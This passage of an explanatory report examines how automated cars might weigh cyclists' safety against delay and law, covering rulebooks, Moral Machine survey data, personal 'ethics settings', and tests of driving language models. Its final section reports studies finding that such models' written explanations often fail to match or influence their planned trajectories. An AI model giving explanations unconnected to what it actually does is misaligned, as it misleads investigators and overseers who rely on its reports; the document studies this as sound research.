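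Equal weights treat people equally only if the scores mean the same thing for each person, and here they don't. A score of 1 means full satisfaction for both the driver and the cyclist, but a score of 0 means complete exasperation for the driver and mortal danger for the cyclist. The same difficulty arose with the units of reward in social value orientation.

### Limits and rankings

If a controller combines reasons in a weighted sum, a long enough delay can justify a closer pass. A fixed minimum passing distance prevents this. Ranking the reasons also prevents it, because a lower-ranked reason then affects the choice only when the higher-ranked ones don't settle it.

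*Rulebooks* are the best-known form of ranking for automated cars. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) defines a rulebook as a finite set of rules with an order of priority, and notes that the rules can come from traffic law, local culture or what customers expect. One rule can rank above another, or two rules can be equivalent or incomparable. Incomparability is useful for the underdetermined choices that Kozlovski describes, which a single score can't express.

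*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains how to compare trajectories when all the rules are ranked by priority. The method finds the most important rule that each trajectory breaks, and the trajectory whose rule has the lower priority is better. If both rules have the same priority, the trajectory with the smaller violation is better. If the violations are also equal, the method compares the next most important rules. A country can add its own rules or priorities to a general rulebook.

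The order of the rules affects how the car drives. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) includes plans for a test car, a Renault Zoe, to pass a stationary vehicle. The car moves out of its lane to leave enough room if the rulebook ranks clearance above staying in lane, and otherwise stays in its lane and passes too close.

The next table applies the three methods to the close pass, the wide pass and staying behind. The minimum gap is 1.5 metres. If the limits allow several options, the car takes the fastest.

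| Method | What the car does | A change that would produce the wide pass |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with equal weights | Passes close | More than three times as much weight on the cyclist as on the policymaker |
| Limits on the gap and on crossing the line | Stays behind | Removing the limit on crossing when the lane is clear |
| Ranking: gap, then line, then delay | Stays behind | Ranking delay above the line |

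Limits and rankings both protect the cyclist from the driver's impatience, but both have weaknesses. A limit doesn't specify what to do when no trajectory satisfies it. If a car is already passing when the cyclist swerves, every option may leave less than 1.5 metres, and the controller still has to choose one. A limit also treats a gap of 1.49 metres as unacceptable and one of 1.51 metres as fully acceptable.

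A ranking of rules works better than hard limits when every option breaks a rule, because the controller can choose the smallest violation. But a strict ranking can produce absurd behaviour. If giving a cyclist as much room as possible came first, the car would never pass him, because staying further back always gives him more room. The top rule needs a distance that counts as enough, such as 1.5 metres, so a workable ranking usually contains limits.

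A weighted sum can behave much like a ranking if its weights are far enough apart. Suppose the violation of a lower rule can't exceed 1, and differences of less than 0.01 in the higher rule don't matter. A weighted sum that gives the higher rule a weight of more than 100 will then always agree with the ranking. Much of the moral disagreement is therefore about how large the weights should be, and starting with equal weights takes an unusually strong moral position. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) uses a related idea to optimise ranked rulebooks through a single adjustable formula, and *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) continues the work on planning with ranked rules.

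Overtaking always trades some of the cyclist's safety for other people's convenience, but the car should not plan a gap smaller than a minimum set by lawmakers, however long the driver has waited. When the gap is below that minimum, the car should look for the least dangerous option and ignore the delay. Above it, the controller can rank the traffic rules, including any exceptions that lawmakers allow. Weighted sums suit the remaining choices, such as the driver's own preference between a quick ride and a smooth one.

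### Who sets the numbers?

So far, the researchers have set the weights themselves. In the trajectory score, they gave the driver, cyclist and policymaker equal weight, then tried other combinations. Strongly favouring the driver led to the closest pass, favouring the cyclist led to the widest, and favouring the policymaker kept the car behind. Near the boundaries between these outcomes, a small change in the weights made the car switch trajectories. Suryana and colleagues say their method doesn't determine which weights are right or whether they should vary with the situation, and they call for research into principled ways to set them.

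They also propose using the method in reverse, to work out which weights would have led a car to choose a given trajectory. A regulator approving a new model could do this without seeing the manufacturer's code. In the example with two passes, if a car regularly chose the close one, the regulator could infer that it gave the cyclist less than three times the policymaker's weight. This works only if the regulator's curves are right, and many sets of weights would fit the same choice. It could still expose a car that treats cyclists much worse than its manufacturer claims.

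Nobody has yet shown that any of these scores match human judgement. The results of the 2020 model, the supervision scheme and the trajectory score all come from simulations, and no driver, cyclist or policymaker rated the trajectories. Studies of drivers and cyclists informed the supervision scheme's thresholds for distance and time, but no such studies support the 0.7 alarm level, and Suryana suggests learning or tuning thresholds from human data. The interviewed experts put safety first, but the formulas don't yet do so, and Suryana says that nobody has implemented or validated the experts' order of priorities within the scoring method.

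A fairly inexpensive first test would be to show cyclists, drivers and traffic officials the four trajectories and ask each group to rank them from its own point of view. If cyclists disliked the closest pass far more than their curve predicts, researchers would need to change the curve before debating the weights. The test would measure what people find acceptable but not whether they are right, since a minimum gap that most drivers accept may still be too small.

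## Can drivers' moral judgements be built into a controller?

The Delft researchers who scored trajectories chose the weights themselves. Other researchers have tried to derive weights from people's moral judgements. They have collected judgements from millions of visitors to a website, proposed a dial that would let each driver choose whom the car protects, and asked philosophers to judge a parent who rushes through a yellow light. How useful this work is depends on what a controller could do with a moral judgement.

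### Duties as limits, consequences as costs

*Deontology* judges an act by whether it respects duties, while consequentialism judges it by its outcomes. Controllers that search for the best plan similarly separate constraints from costs, so Thornton, Gerdes and colleagues mapped duties to constraints and consequences to costs. A judgement about whose safety matters more can also enter the cost as a weight on each person's risk.

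In this invented example, a car is behind the cyclist again, and its controller chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest cost:

cost = w_cyc × cyclist's risk + w_pass × passenger's risk + 0.05 × seconds of delay

The risks are in serious injuries per million manoeuvres. Both weights are 1 in the first cost column. In the second, the passenger's weight is 1.6 and the cyclist's is 0.4.

| Manoeuvre | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Delay | Cost, equal weights | Cost, passenger favoured |
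|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past in lane | 4 | 0 | 0 s | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Pass across the solid line | 1 | 1 | 0 s | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Stay behind | 0.5 | 0 | 60 s | 3.5 | 3.2 |

With equal weights, the car crosses the line. If the designers treat the ban on crossing as a duty, it becomes a constraint that removes this option, and the car stays behind. If they leave out the constraint and favour the passenger, the car squeezes past, because that is safest for her.

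The mapping doesn't determine which duties should be constraints. Even for a duty not to endanger the cyclist, designers must set an acceptable level of risk, which requires weighing consequences.

### Forty million verdicts

Visitors to the Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016, chose which of two groups an automated car with failed brakes should spare. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

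Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 tested six characteristics twice each: sex, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of characters. The website also varied which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Awad and colleagues could therefore estimate nine preferences at once, each as a difference in the probability of being spared. For age the difference is 0.49, which corresponds to saving the younger group about three times out of four.

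People most strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They had only weak preferences for saving pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course over swerving. This is awkward for an engineer, because a car's systems can determine with certainty who is inside it and whether it is swerving, but can only estimate someone's age.

Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by their residents' answers and found three clusters, which they call Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster, mostly Latin America and places with French influence, showed a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a strong preference for sparing women. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving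 of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Within the sample, no preference changed direction with people's age, sex, income, education, politics or religion.

The website's visitors chose to take part, so they aren't a representative sample of their countries' populations. Awad and colleagues argue that the answers are still informative because they fit known cultural patterns, and that the visitors probably resemble the first people who will buy self-driving cars. The researchers present the results as the start of a public conversation.

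That caution is necessary because a preference can be both common and wrong. Visitors were somewhat more willing to save executives than homeless people, and a larger sample would only measure this prejudice more precisely. In 2017, a German government ethics commission proposed rules that forbid any distinction based on personal features such as age. This conflicts with the preference for saving the young, one of the three strongest in the data. Awad and colleagues warn that the commission will have to explain its rule when a car first kills a child to spare an adult, though they don't say it should adopt the public's preference instead. The commission's report prepared the way for Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) describes the Act's treatment of these dilemmas as "(non-)regulation".

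### A vote among fitted models

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people on the website to build a system that could choose for a car.

They describe each outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many people of each type it affects, whether they are passengers, and whether they are crossing legally. Each voter gets a list of 23 weights, β, which gives the probability that she prefers outcome x to outcome z:

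P(x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

The term β · (x − z) multiplies each difference between the outcomes by its weight and adds up the results. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the total into a probability, so 0 becomes 0.5 and 1 becomes 0.84. If a voter's weight is 0.5 for each person saved, and one outcome saves two more people but is otherwise the same, she will choose it 84% of the time. The program searches for the weights that best fit her actual choices, as in inverse reinforcement learning.

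A car in an emergency has no time to run 1.3 million models, so Noothigattu and colleagues average the models' weights beforehand. The car then picks the outcome with the highest average score. They prove that, for this kind of model, the same option wins under any voting rule that treats voters equally, treats options equally, and never penalises an option for gaining support, so engineers don't have to choose between the common voting rules.

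The averaged model chose the same winner as a vote among the individual models in 98.2% of 3,000 tests with two options, and in 95.1% of tests with ten. Averaging therefore loses little, but these tests don't measure whether the individual models describe the voters correctly. That is doubtful, because each voter made only about 14 comparisons. With simulated voters, the method found the right winner 84.3% of the time when each voter had made 30 comparisons, and 92.4% of the time when each had made 100.

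More data per person helps. In a related project on distributing donated food, a few dozen donors, volunteers and recipients took part, many of them answering up to 100 questions. The resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. The participants also knew the subject well, while not everyone who visits a website posing dilemmas about killing pedestrians does.

Averaging can also hide disagreement. Suppose two voters lean slightly towards staying in lane, each with a weight of 0.2, and a third strongly prefers swerving, with a weight of −1. The average is −0.2, so the car swerves although two of the three prefer staying in lane. In this model, people who answer more consistently have larger weights, and therefore more influence.

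*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) responds to concerns that a single combined model may be unfair. It fits one model per country, because 13 answers are too few to model one person accurately, and combines the country models' votes under rules meant to give each group its share of the decisions over time. If 60% of voters always want one thing and 40% another, majority rule gives the larger group every decision, while a proportional rule gives it about six in ten. This is fair when friends are choosing restaurants, but in traffic it could make a pedestrian's survival depend on which group's turn it is to decide.

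Noothigattu and colleagues reasonably argue that philosophers have not agreed on the correct principles, that a car has to do something, and that combining many people's views should cancel out individual mistakes. They would use the vote only after every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law has not settled it. But averaging cancels only mistakes that differ from person to person, and voters share the preference for executives. A designer could delete social status from the 23 numbers, but would then be overruling the voters on moral grounds, which the vote was supposed to make unnecessary.

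### The ethical knob

Another possibility is to let the person in the car choose. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) proposes a control with three settings. On "altruistic", the car sacrifices its passengers to save others. On "egoistic", it does the reverse, and on "impartial", it minimises the number of deaths.

Their argument for letting the passenger choose is mainly legal. A human driver who stays on course to save her own life may be able to plead necessity, even if several pedestrians die. A programmer who makes the same choice for her in advance is in no danger and probably can't. If the passenger makes the choice herself, she can plead necessity again, though she might still have to pay damages. Because she chooses the setting before any accident, however, she can't claim that she merely let the car continue. If her own life isn't at stake, the car should therefore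 save as many people as possible, whatever the setting.

Real crashes are uncertain, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous version. The passenger's life gets a weight between 0 and 1, the other person's life gets the remainder, and the car compares

weight of the life × probability of death

for each option. The first two rows and the last are their examples. The third shows the second case with impartial weights.

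| Passenger's weight | Passenger's risk if the car swerves | Pedestrian's risk if it goes straight | Weighted risks | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 90% | 0.30 and 0.36 | Swerves |
| 0.6 | 50% | 70% | 0.30 and 0.28 | Goes straight |
| 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 0.25 and 0.35 | Swerves |
| 0.95 | 10% | 100% | 0.095 and 0.05 | Goes straight |

In the last row, the car spares its passenger a one-in-ten risk by doing something that is certain to kill the pedestrian. Contissa and colleagues doubt this would be legal. They say that each legal system would have to set a limit on selfishness, that a manufacturer whose knob allows illegal settings should share liability, and that selfish drivers should at least pay more for insurance.

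Even an impartial setting requires a rule for combining risks. Suppose going straight gives one pedestrian a 90% chance of dying, and swerving gives each of three passers-by a 60% chance. A car that minimises expected deaths goes straight, because that gives 0.9 expected deaths and swerving gives 1.8. A car that protects whoever would be worst off, a rule inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, swerves, because the highest risk anyone faces is then 60% instead of 90%. Contissa and colleagues find the choice to swerve counterintuitive. Someone who didn't know which of the four people she would be would have a 22.5% chance of dying if the car went straight and 45% if it swerved.

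### What happens if everyone chooses

Contissa and colleagues also report the main objection to personal settings. Gogoll and Müller argue that such settings lead to a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each person's best choice makes everyone worse off, so one mandatory setting that minimises harm would be in everyone's interest.

Suppose two people own cars and also walk on the same streets. An owner who chooses the selfish setting lowers their own yearly risk of death by 1 in a million and raises the other person's by 2 in a million. The table shows the first owner's risk per million.

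| | Other owner is impartial | Other owner is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| She is impartial | 4 | 6 |
| She is selfish | 3 | 5 |

She is safer if she is selfish, whatever the other owner does. The same is true for him, so both end up with a risk of 5 when they could have had 4. People without a car fare even worse, because they bear the added risk and have no knob of their own to adjust.

Surveys suggest that people face this conflict. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger to save a greater number of pedestrians, even when they imagined riding with their own child. But Contissa and colleagues note that participants preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers, and that most disapproved of a law requiring cars to be impartial. People also disagree on the moral question. Suryana and colleagues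 cite a 2021 study in which participants favoured cars programmed to protect their occupants at all costs.

Supporters of the knob can use this to argue that if people refuse to buy cars with a mandatory impartial setting, they will keep driving themselves. If automated cars are much safer, that could lead to more deaths than selfish settings would. This argument assumes that a rule for extremely rare crashes would really put buyers off, which a survey can't establish.

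Others reject the choice between personal and mandatory ethics settings. *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* (2022) argues for a hybrid, drawing on research into how the presentation of options affects people's choices. *No ethics settings for autonomous vehicles* argues that cars should have no such setting, because both kinds program a car to choose one human life over another, which is bound to cause serious moral damage. A car without a setting still has to do something, such as brake in its lane, and its designers can roughly foresee who will get hurt, though they would at least not have ranked anyone's life.

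Letting drivers adjust a car's ethical settings within strict legal limits seems acceptable for decisions that affect only the people in the car, but a mandatory setting is better for decisions that put cyclists or pedestrians at risk.

### Judging an ordinary drive

Very few drivers will ever have to choose whom to kill, but nearly all face everyday moral decisions, such as what to do at a yellow light. Veljko Dubljević and his colleagues at North Carolina State University use the *agent-deed-consequence model* to study moral judgements of such everyday situations. According to this model, people judge a situation by the character and intentions of the person involved, whether the action respects the rules, and how things turn out. These three factors correspond to virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism.

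Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025), in *Morality on the road*, tested the model on 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy. In one of two stories, a caring or abusive parent rushing a child to school comes to a yellow light. The parent either stops or speeds up, and the child either arrives on time or misses school after a minor accident. Each participant read one randomly chosen version of each story and rated how acceptable the driver's action was, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (completely).

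All three components affected the ratings in the expected direction. The researchers also expected people who favoured consequentialism to care more about the outcome, and people who favoured deontology to care more about the rules, but they found no such difference. This is limited evidence that the two groups judge alike, because the questionnaire that measured moral preferences was not very reliable (0.635 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and only 37 participants fell into the deontological group.

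Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, repeated the test with more realistic scenes. In their first study, 231 professional ethicists read descriptions and 226 watched computer-generated videos of the same events. The researchers had recruited 796 people but excluded 339 for incomplete surveys, uniform answers or signs of being bots. A second study put lay people in a more immersive 360-degree simulation. The driver's character had a strong and consistent effect, while the effects of obeying the rules and avoiding a collision were less robust. Whether people read about the events or watched them also changed the effects, in mixed ways. Ethicists who held different theories again tended to agree.

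Cecchini and colleagues see this agreement as a sign that designers could base a car's decisions on shared judgements. In the AlphaGalileo press release *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions*, Dubljević says that training cars to make moral decisions requires quantifiable data of this kind. He says his team began with philosophers because they would be the most detail-oriented critics. The approach has an advantage over the Moral Machine because it covers everyday driving situations.

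However, the strongest finding is also the hardest to use. If people rate an abusive parent's stop at a yellow light as less acceptable than a caring parent's, they are probably judging the parent as well as the stop, since both drove equally well. A controller only has to choose whether to stop. If it were designed to match these ratings, it could drive differently depending on how much people would like its passenger.

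Cecchini and colleagues suggest that a car's goals and driving style can stand in for a driver's character, because harsh acceleration and late braking look inconsiderate. This is plausible, and it would let engineers express character as ordinary penalties on acceleration and distance. But the experiments described human drivers, so they don't show that people judge an automated car's style the same way. Intentions also matter when they change the reasons for an action, as they do for a driver rushing to the emergency room, but the car would need information about them.

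### From a verdict to a policy

People in these studies usually judge an event whose outcome they know, whereas a controller has to act before the outcome is certain. In the Moral Machine, every death was certain, as were each character's age and profession. Awad and colleagues call this certainty technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable.

People's moral judgements of a driving decision can depend on its outcome. In one experiment in *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), people judged automated cars when the estimated chance of a collision was either 50% or unknown. A collision made the car's action much less acceptable to them if it had swerved, but made hardly any difference if it had stayed in its lane. The car couldn't have predicted the outcome, so at least part of that judgement was about luck. A controller trained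 on such judgements would learn to avoid swerving partly because people judge swerves more harshly when they end in a collision.

Ratings also give too little weight to small risks of death. On a scale from 1 to 10, even a death can lower the rating by no more than 9 points. If a manoeuvre has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone, the expected rating falls by at most 0.00009, so a car that maximised the rating would take that risk for almost any improvement in courtesy. A designer can prevent this with a separate limit on risk, but the ratings don't provide that limit.

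It is less clear how far people's choices in hypothetical dilemmas differ from what they would do in a real one. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017), participants drove in virtual reality and chose between two lanes with different obstacles. Their choices mostly fitted a utilitarian pattern. Cecchini and colleagues cite similar studies in which drivers saved larger groups and younger people, much as visitors to the Moral Machine did. This agreement is reassuring, but nobody in the simulators could get hurt. There is a larger gap between the kind of car people approve of and the kind they want to ride in.

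A moral judgement that is right for one crash may still make a poor general rule, because a manufacturer's choice applies to every car it sells and other people adapt to it. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* describes a default rule of braking and staying in lane. In some crashes, this would kill more people than swerving, but pedestrians and other drivers would know what to expect. They couldn't predict the behaviour of a car that might swerve into them to save more people. This is a consequentialist argument for following a rule. A survey that shows people one crash at a time can't test it, because the benefit comes from crashes that are avoided when people know what the car will do and get out of the way.

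Moral verdicts are therefore more useful for checking a driving policy than for setting one. If most people find a policy unacceptable, its designers should find out why before they release it, and lawmakers can turn a well-founded objection into a constraint. Designers need different evidence to choose the weights in the cost function. Awad and colleagues point out that cars will have to divide risk between people even when no harm is inevitable, as the car behind the cyclist does when it selects how long to wait. Its designers must decide how many seconds of delay are worth a given reduction in the cyclist's risk, and neither the Moral Machine's visitors nor the surveyed philosophers had to answer that question.

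## Do driving systems built on language models respond to reasons?

An engineer could describe the situation to a language model in ordinary words and ask what the car should do, instead of choosing a weight for every second of delay. A *vision-language model* takes images and text and produces text. Given a picture of the cyclist and a note that a van is coming, it can output the advice "stay behind" for a conventional planner, which does the steering. A *vision-language-action model* also produces the trajectory. Both kinds can produce a reason for each decision in plain language, which a weighted sum can't.

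The reason a driving system gives may have had nothing to do with its decision. People often justify something after they have done it, and a language model can write a plausible justification for almost any manoeuvre. If a car stays behind a cyclist and its screen shows "keeping back for the cyclist's safety", that reason may or may not have influenced the car's trajectory. The tracking condition requires the car's behaviour to respond to reasons, so a good explanation is not enough to meet it.

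### Where the explanations come from

The chip maker NVIDIA publishes a family of vision-language-action models called Alpamayo, which other companies can adapt. NVIDIA (2026) announced Alpamayo 1 in January as a "teacher" for smaller models, not as software to run directly in a car. NVIDIA claims that the model's written reasoning can "explain why a vehicle makes specific decisions".

The model works in two stages. First, a language model takes camera images and a record of the car's recent movement and writes a sentence such as "slow down for the pedestrian at the crossing". A second network then refines random noise into a trajectory for about the next six seconds. According to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), the model's fixed instructions tell it to write the reasoning before the trajectory. But the second network also has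 access to what the language model extracted from the images, so it could produce a sensible trajectory without using the sentence.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) explains how NVIDIA's researchers trained an earlier version to write these sentences. A labeler, either a human or a program, selects a video clip in which a car does something definite and marks the moment of decision. The labeler then picks what the car did next from a list of seven speed decisions and eight steering decisions, notes what in the earlier footage could have caused it, and combines the two in a sentence. The sentence may not cite anything that happened after the decision, because the model wouldn't have that footage when deciding. Older datasets often cited later events or gave uninformative reasons such as sunny weather.

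This labelling method is more careful than earlier practice, but it still works backwards from the manoeuvre to its cause. Suppose the recorded driver slowed behind a cyclist because she had been fined for speeding the week before. The label will give the cyclist as the cause, which is a good reason for slowing down but may not be the reason she slowed. The suggested causes include traffic lights, lane markings, weather and the intended route. The list is open-ended, but its examples do not include a driver's hurry or her wish to be considerate.

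A further stage of training rewards the model for reasoning that a larger language model rates highly, and for trajectories that match that reasoning. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that this raised the reasoning quality score by 45% and the consistency between reasoning and action by 37%. The finished system planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only trajectories. Learning from explanations therefore seems to help a model drive, but the explanation it writes in a particular situation may still have no effect on how it drives in that situation.

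The latest version for road vehicles is Alpamayo 2 Edge, which NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduced in November. In December, NVIDIA (2026) extended it to robots and off-road driving. Alpamayo 2 Edge is small enough to run on a car's own computer, and it saves time by writing out its reasoning only when needed. If it treats passing a cyclist as routine, there will be no written reason to check afterwards.

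NVIDIA also uses a scoring model, AlpaJudge, to grade the reasoning in line with human ratings and supply rewards during training. This could improve the explanations without making the trajectory more dependent on them. People are also becoming less involved in writing the examples. According to Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis*, NVIDIA has released a program that labels raw driving data with causes and decisions without human annotators.

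### Changing the explanation

If a model's written reasoning guides the trajectory it plans, changing the reasoning should change the trajectory. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They let each model write its reasoning about a recorded scene, altered the text, and had the model plan again from the same images.

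In some runs they deleted the text or replaced it with dots. In others they inserted a decision from another scene or changed the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". Rewording alone might affect a model slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They also blanked the cameras to see how far the trajectory would move without images. The table shows the average effect of each change as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras.

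| Model | Text deleted | Replaced with dots | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% |
| ORION | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% |

(ORION's figures come from a different set of recordings. The negative figure means that the rewritten decision had slightly less effect than the paraphrase.)

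AutoVLA and ORION need some text, but its meaning matters much less. Alpamayo-1.5, a 2026 model, plans almost the same path with no text at all, yet a false sentence can make it plan a wrong path. Manalu and colleagues call the connection between reasoning and action weak. That seems a little harsh for Alpamayo-1.5, because the comparison is with blanking every camera, which is a drastic change. The rewritten decision moved the end of the model's path about 2 metres further than the paraphrase did, which is more than the width of most cars and a large difference for a cyclist.

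Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 have the same architecture, but the tested version of R1 had not gone through the reward-based training stage. Alpamayo-1.5 responds more consistently to the meaning of its text, so the reward-based training may have helped. The comparison covers only two models, and Manalu and colleagues didn't test the Alpamayo 2 models.

They also checked whether the unaltered text matched the path. When AutoVLA's text described a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in 66 of 74 scenes, taken from the same recordings used for the Alpamayo models. The path matched the text in only 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, no better than chance. The measure may partly explain these low rates, since a car that moves slightly left on a road bending right can still end up to the right of its original heading.

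Other mismatches are harder to dismiss. Manalu and colleagues digitally erased the object that a model had given as its reason, and the text the model then produced never mentioned the missing object. But the path didn't always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. After the edit, its text described nudging left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed roughly the same.

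AutoVLA's written explanation matches its path about nine times in ten, but changing the explanation's meaning has little effect on the path, probably because the model derives both from the same images. An investigator who read the saved text after a crash would usually find an accurate description of what the car did, but could be wrong to treat the text as the cause of the car's actions. Manalu and colleagues cite earlier work by Song and colleagues, who trained driving models with and without written reasoning, found that planning could remain strong without it, and suggested that the reasoning was a by-product.

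### Thirteen reasons and a solid line

These experiments altered text that the models had written. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) instead put human reasons into the instructions and tested whether those reasons changed the models' decisions. They asked three of OpenAI's vision-language models (GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini and nano) whether an automated car should overtake the cyclist from the earlier example, on a road with solid double lines, or stay behind.

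Each model received a still image from a driving simulator and a written description of the scene. The cyclist was riding 10 metres ahead at 13 km/h, and the car had been following him for 24 seconds. Suryana and colleagues chose this delay because earlier research suggested that cyclists become uncomfortable after about 10 seconds and drivers impatient after about 15.

The basic prompt told the model only that it was making decisions for an automated vehicle. A longer version added the 13 categories of reasons from the expert interviews, with instructions to always put avoiding physical harm first and to weigh the other considerations, including legality, efficiency and comfort, against each other. Some prompts also told the model to reason step by step, or to compare the benefits and risks of both options before choosing.

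Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the researchers ran each version 30 times. The table shows how often each model chose to overtake on an empty road.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With the reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| With the reasons, step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| With the reasons, comparing both options | 30 | 25 | 11 |

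No model overtook without the reasons, even when told to reason step by step or compare the options. When given the reasons, the largest model overtook every time under both methods. In a follow-up test with GPT-4.1, all 360 answers included an acknowledgment that crossing the line was illegal, so the largest model wasn't ignoring the law.

In that follow-up, Suryana and colleagues varied the traffic and the length of the answer but always included the reasons in the prompt. The figures show how often GPT-4.1 overtook.

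| Situation | Step by step, any length | Step by step, a few sentences | Comparing options, any length | Comparing options, a few sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 50% | 97% | 77% | 97% |
| Oncoming car, 8.5 seconds from collision | 30% | 0% | 93% | 0% |
| Car behind, nothing oncoming | 17% | 10% | 40% | 3% |

The paper describes the answer length in the first experiment as unlimited in the methods section but as a few sentences in the results section. The second table supports the results section, because a model that overtook 30 times out of 30 is unlikely to overtake only 15 times when the same test is repeated.

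For the next stage, the researchers chose the prompt that compared both options, partly because the model still overtook 93% of the time with this prompt when a car was coming. They count this as agreement with the experts. But the experts had watched a clip in which the opposite lane was empty, so their answer doesn't carry over to a road with oncoming traffic. Suryana himself concludes in his dissertation that the experts' reasons depend on context.

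*CARE-Drive* also overstates the interview results when it says that a clear majority of experts recommended overtaking. They were a majority only if the count includes the five who expected the human to take the wheel. A time to collision of 8.5 seconds is generous, though, which counts in the model's favour. Suryana and colleagues cite a study of real traffic in which drivers passed cyclists with an average of 3.3 seconds to spare.

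### What changed the decision

The main experiment used GPT-4.1, the 13 reasons and a scene with an oncoming car. Suryana and colleagues tested 120 combinations of five factors, with 30 runs of each, or 3,600 decisions in all. They summarised the results in a formula for the probability p of overtaking:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −1.953 + 3.015T + 1.330B − 0.872U − 0.049F − 4.184L

T is the time to collision with the oncoming car, scaled so that 1.7 seconds is 0 and 8.5 seconds is 1. F is the time spent following the cyclist, scaled so that 12 seconds is 0 and 24 seconds is 1. B is 1 if there is a car behind, U is 1 if the passenger is in a hurry, and L is 1 if the prompt asks for an answer of only a few sentences. Otherwise, each of these three is 0. A positive coefficient means that the term makes overtaking more likely.

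The effect of following time was too small to distinguish from chance (a p-value of 0.702). The others were all clear (p-values below 0.001).

With the longest time to collision and a car behind, the sum is −1.953 + 3.015 + 1.330 = 2.392. The probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−2.392)), or about 92%. The table shows some other cases, calculated the same way, all with a following time of 12 seconds.

| Time to collision | Car behind | Passenger in a hurry | Answer | Sum | Chance of overtaking |
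|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 s | No | No | Any length | −1.953 | 12% |
| 8.5 s | No | No | Any length | 1.062 | 74% |
| 8.5 s | Yes | No | Any length | 2.392 | 92% |
| 8.5 s | Yes | Yes | Any length | 1.520 | 82% |
| 8.5 s | Yes | No | A few sentences | −1.792 | 14% |

Asking for a short answer cuts the chance from 92% to 14%. In the formula, this has the same effect as bringing the oncoming car 9.4 seconds closer, although the times to collision in the experiment differed by only 6.8 seconds.

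These percentages are estimates from a formula that fits only roughly. For an oncoming car 8.5 seconds away, no car behind and 24 seconds of following, the formula gives 73% with unlimited answers, but the rate in the earlier test with the same prompt was 93%. In the formula, more time to collision always makes overtaking more likely, but in some conditions the observed rate fell again at the longest times.

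The oddest result is that the passenger's hurry made overtaking less likely. Suryana and colleagues expected it to make overtaking more likely, as time pressure does for human drivers. Being late for work is at least a weak reason to pass, and it is hard to see how it could be a reason to stay behind, though a designer might welcome the caution. Perhaps the word "hurry" leads the model to write about the dangers of rushing, which someone could check by reading the answers.

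### Should the length of an answer matter?

A request for a short answer contains no information about the road, so a system that responded to reasons should make the same choice with or without it. Suryana and colleagues describe the model's responsiveness as real but uneven, and think the length limit restricts how much the model can reason. This is plausible, because each word a language model writes becomes part of the input for the next. On this view, a length limit is like making a driver decide before she has had time to think, and the answers given without a limit show how well the model can respond to reasons.

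The results in the three traffic situations don't fit this defence very well. If longer reasoning made the model more responsive to reasons, it should distinguish better between a clear road and a dangerous one when its answers have no length limit. When it compared both options at length, GPT-4.1 overtook in 23 of 30 runs on the empty road and 28 of 30 with a car coming towards it. That difference could be chance, but the model clearly wasn't more cautious when a car was coming. With short answers, it overtook almost every time on the empty road and never with an oncoming car.

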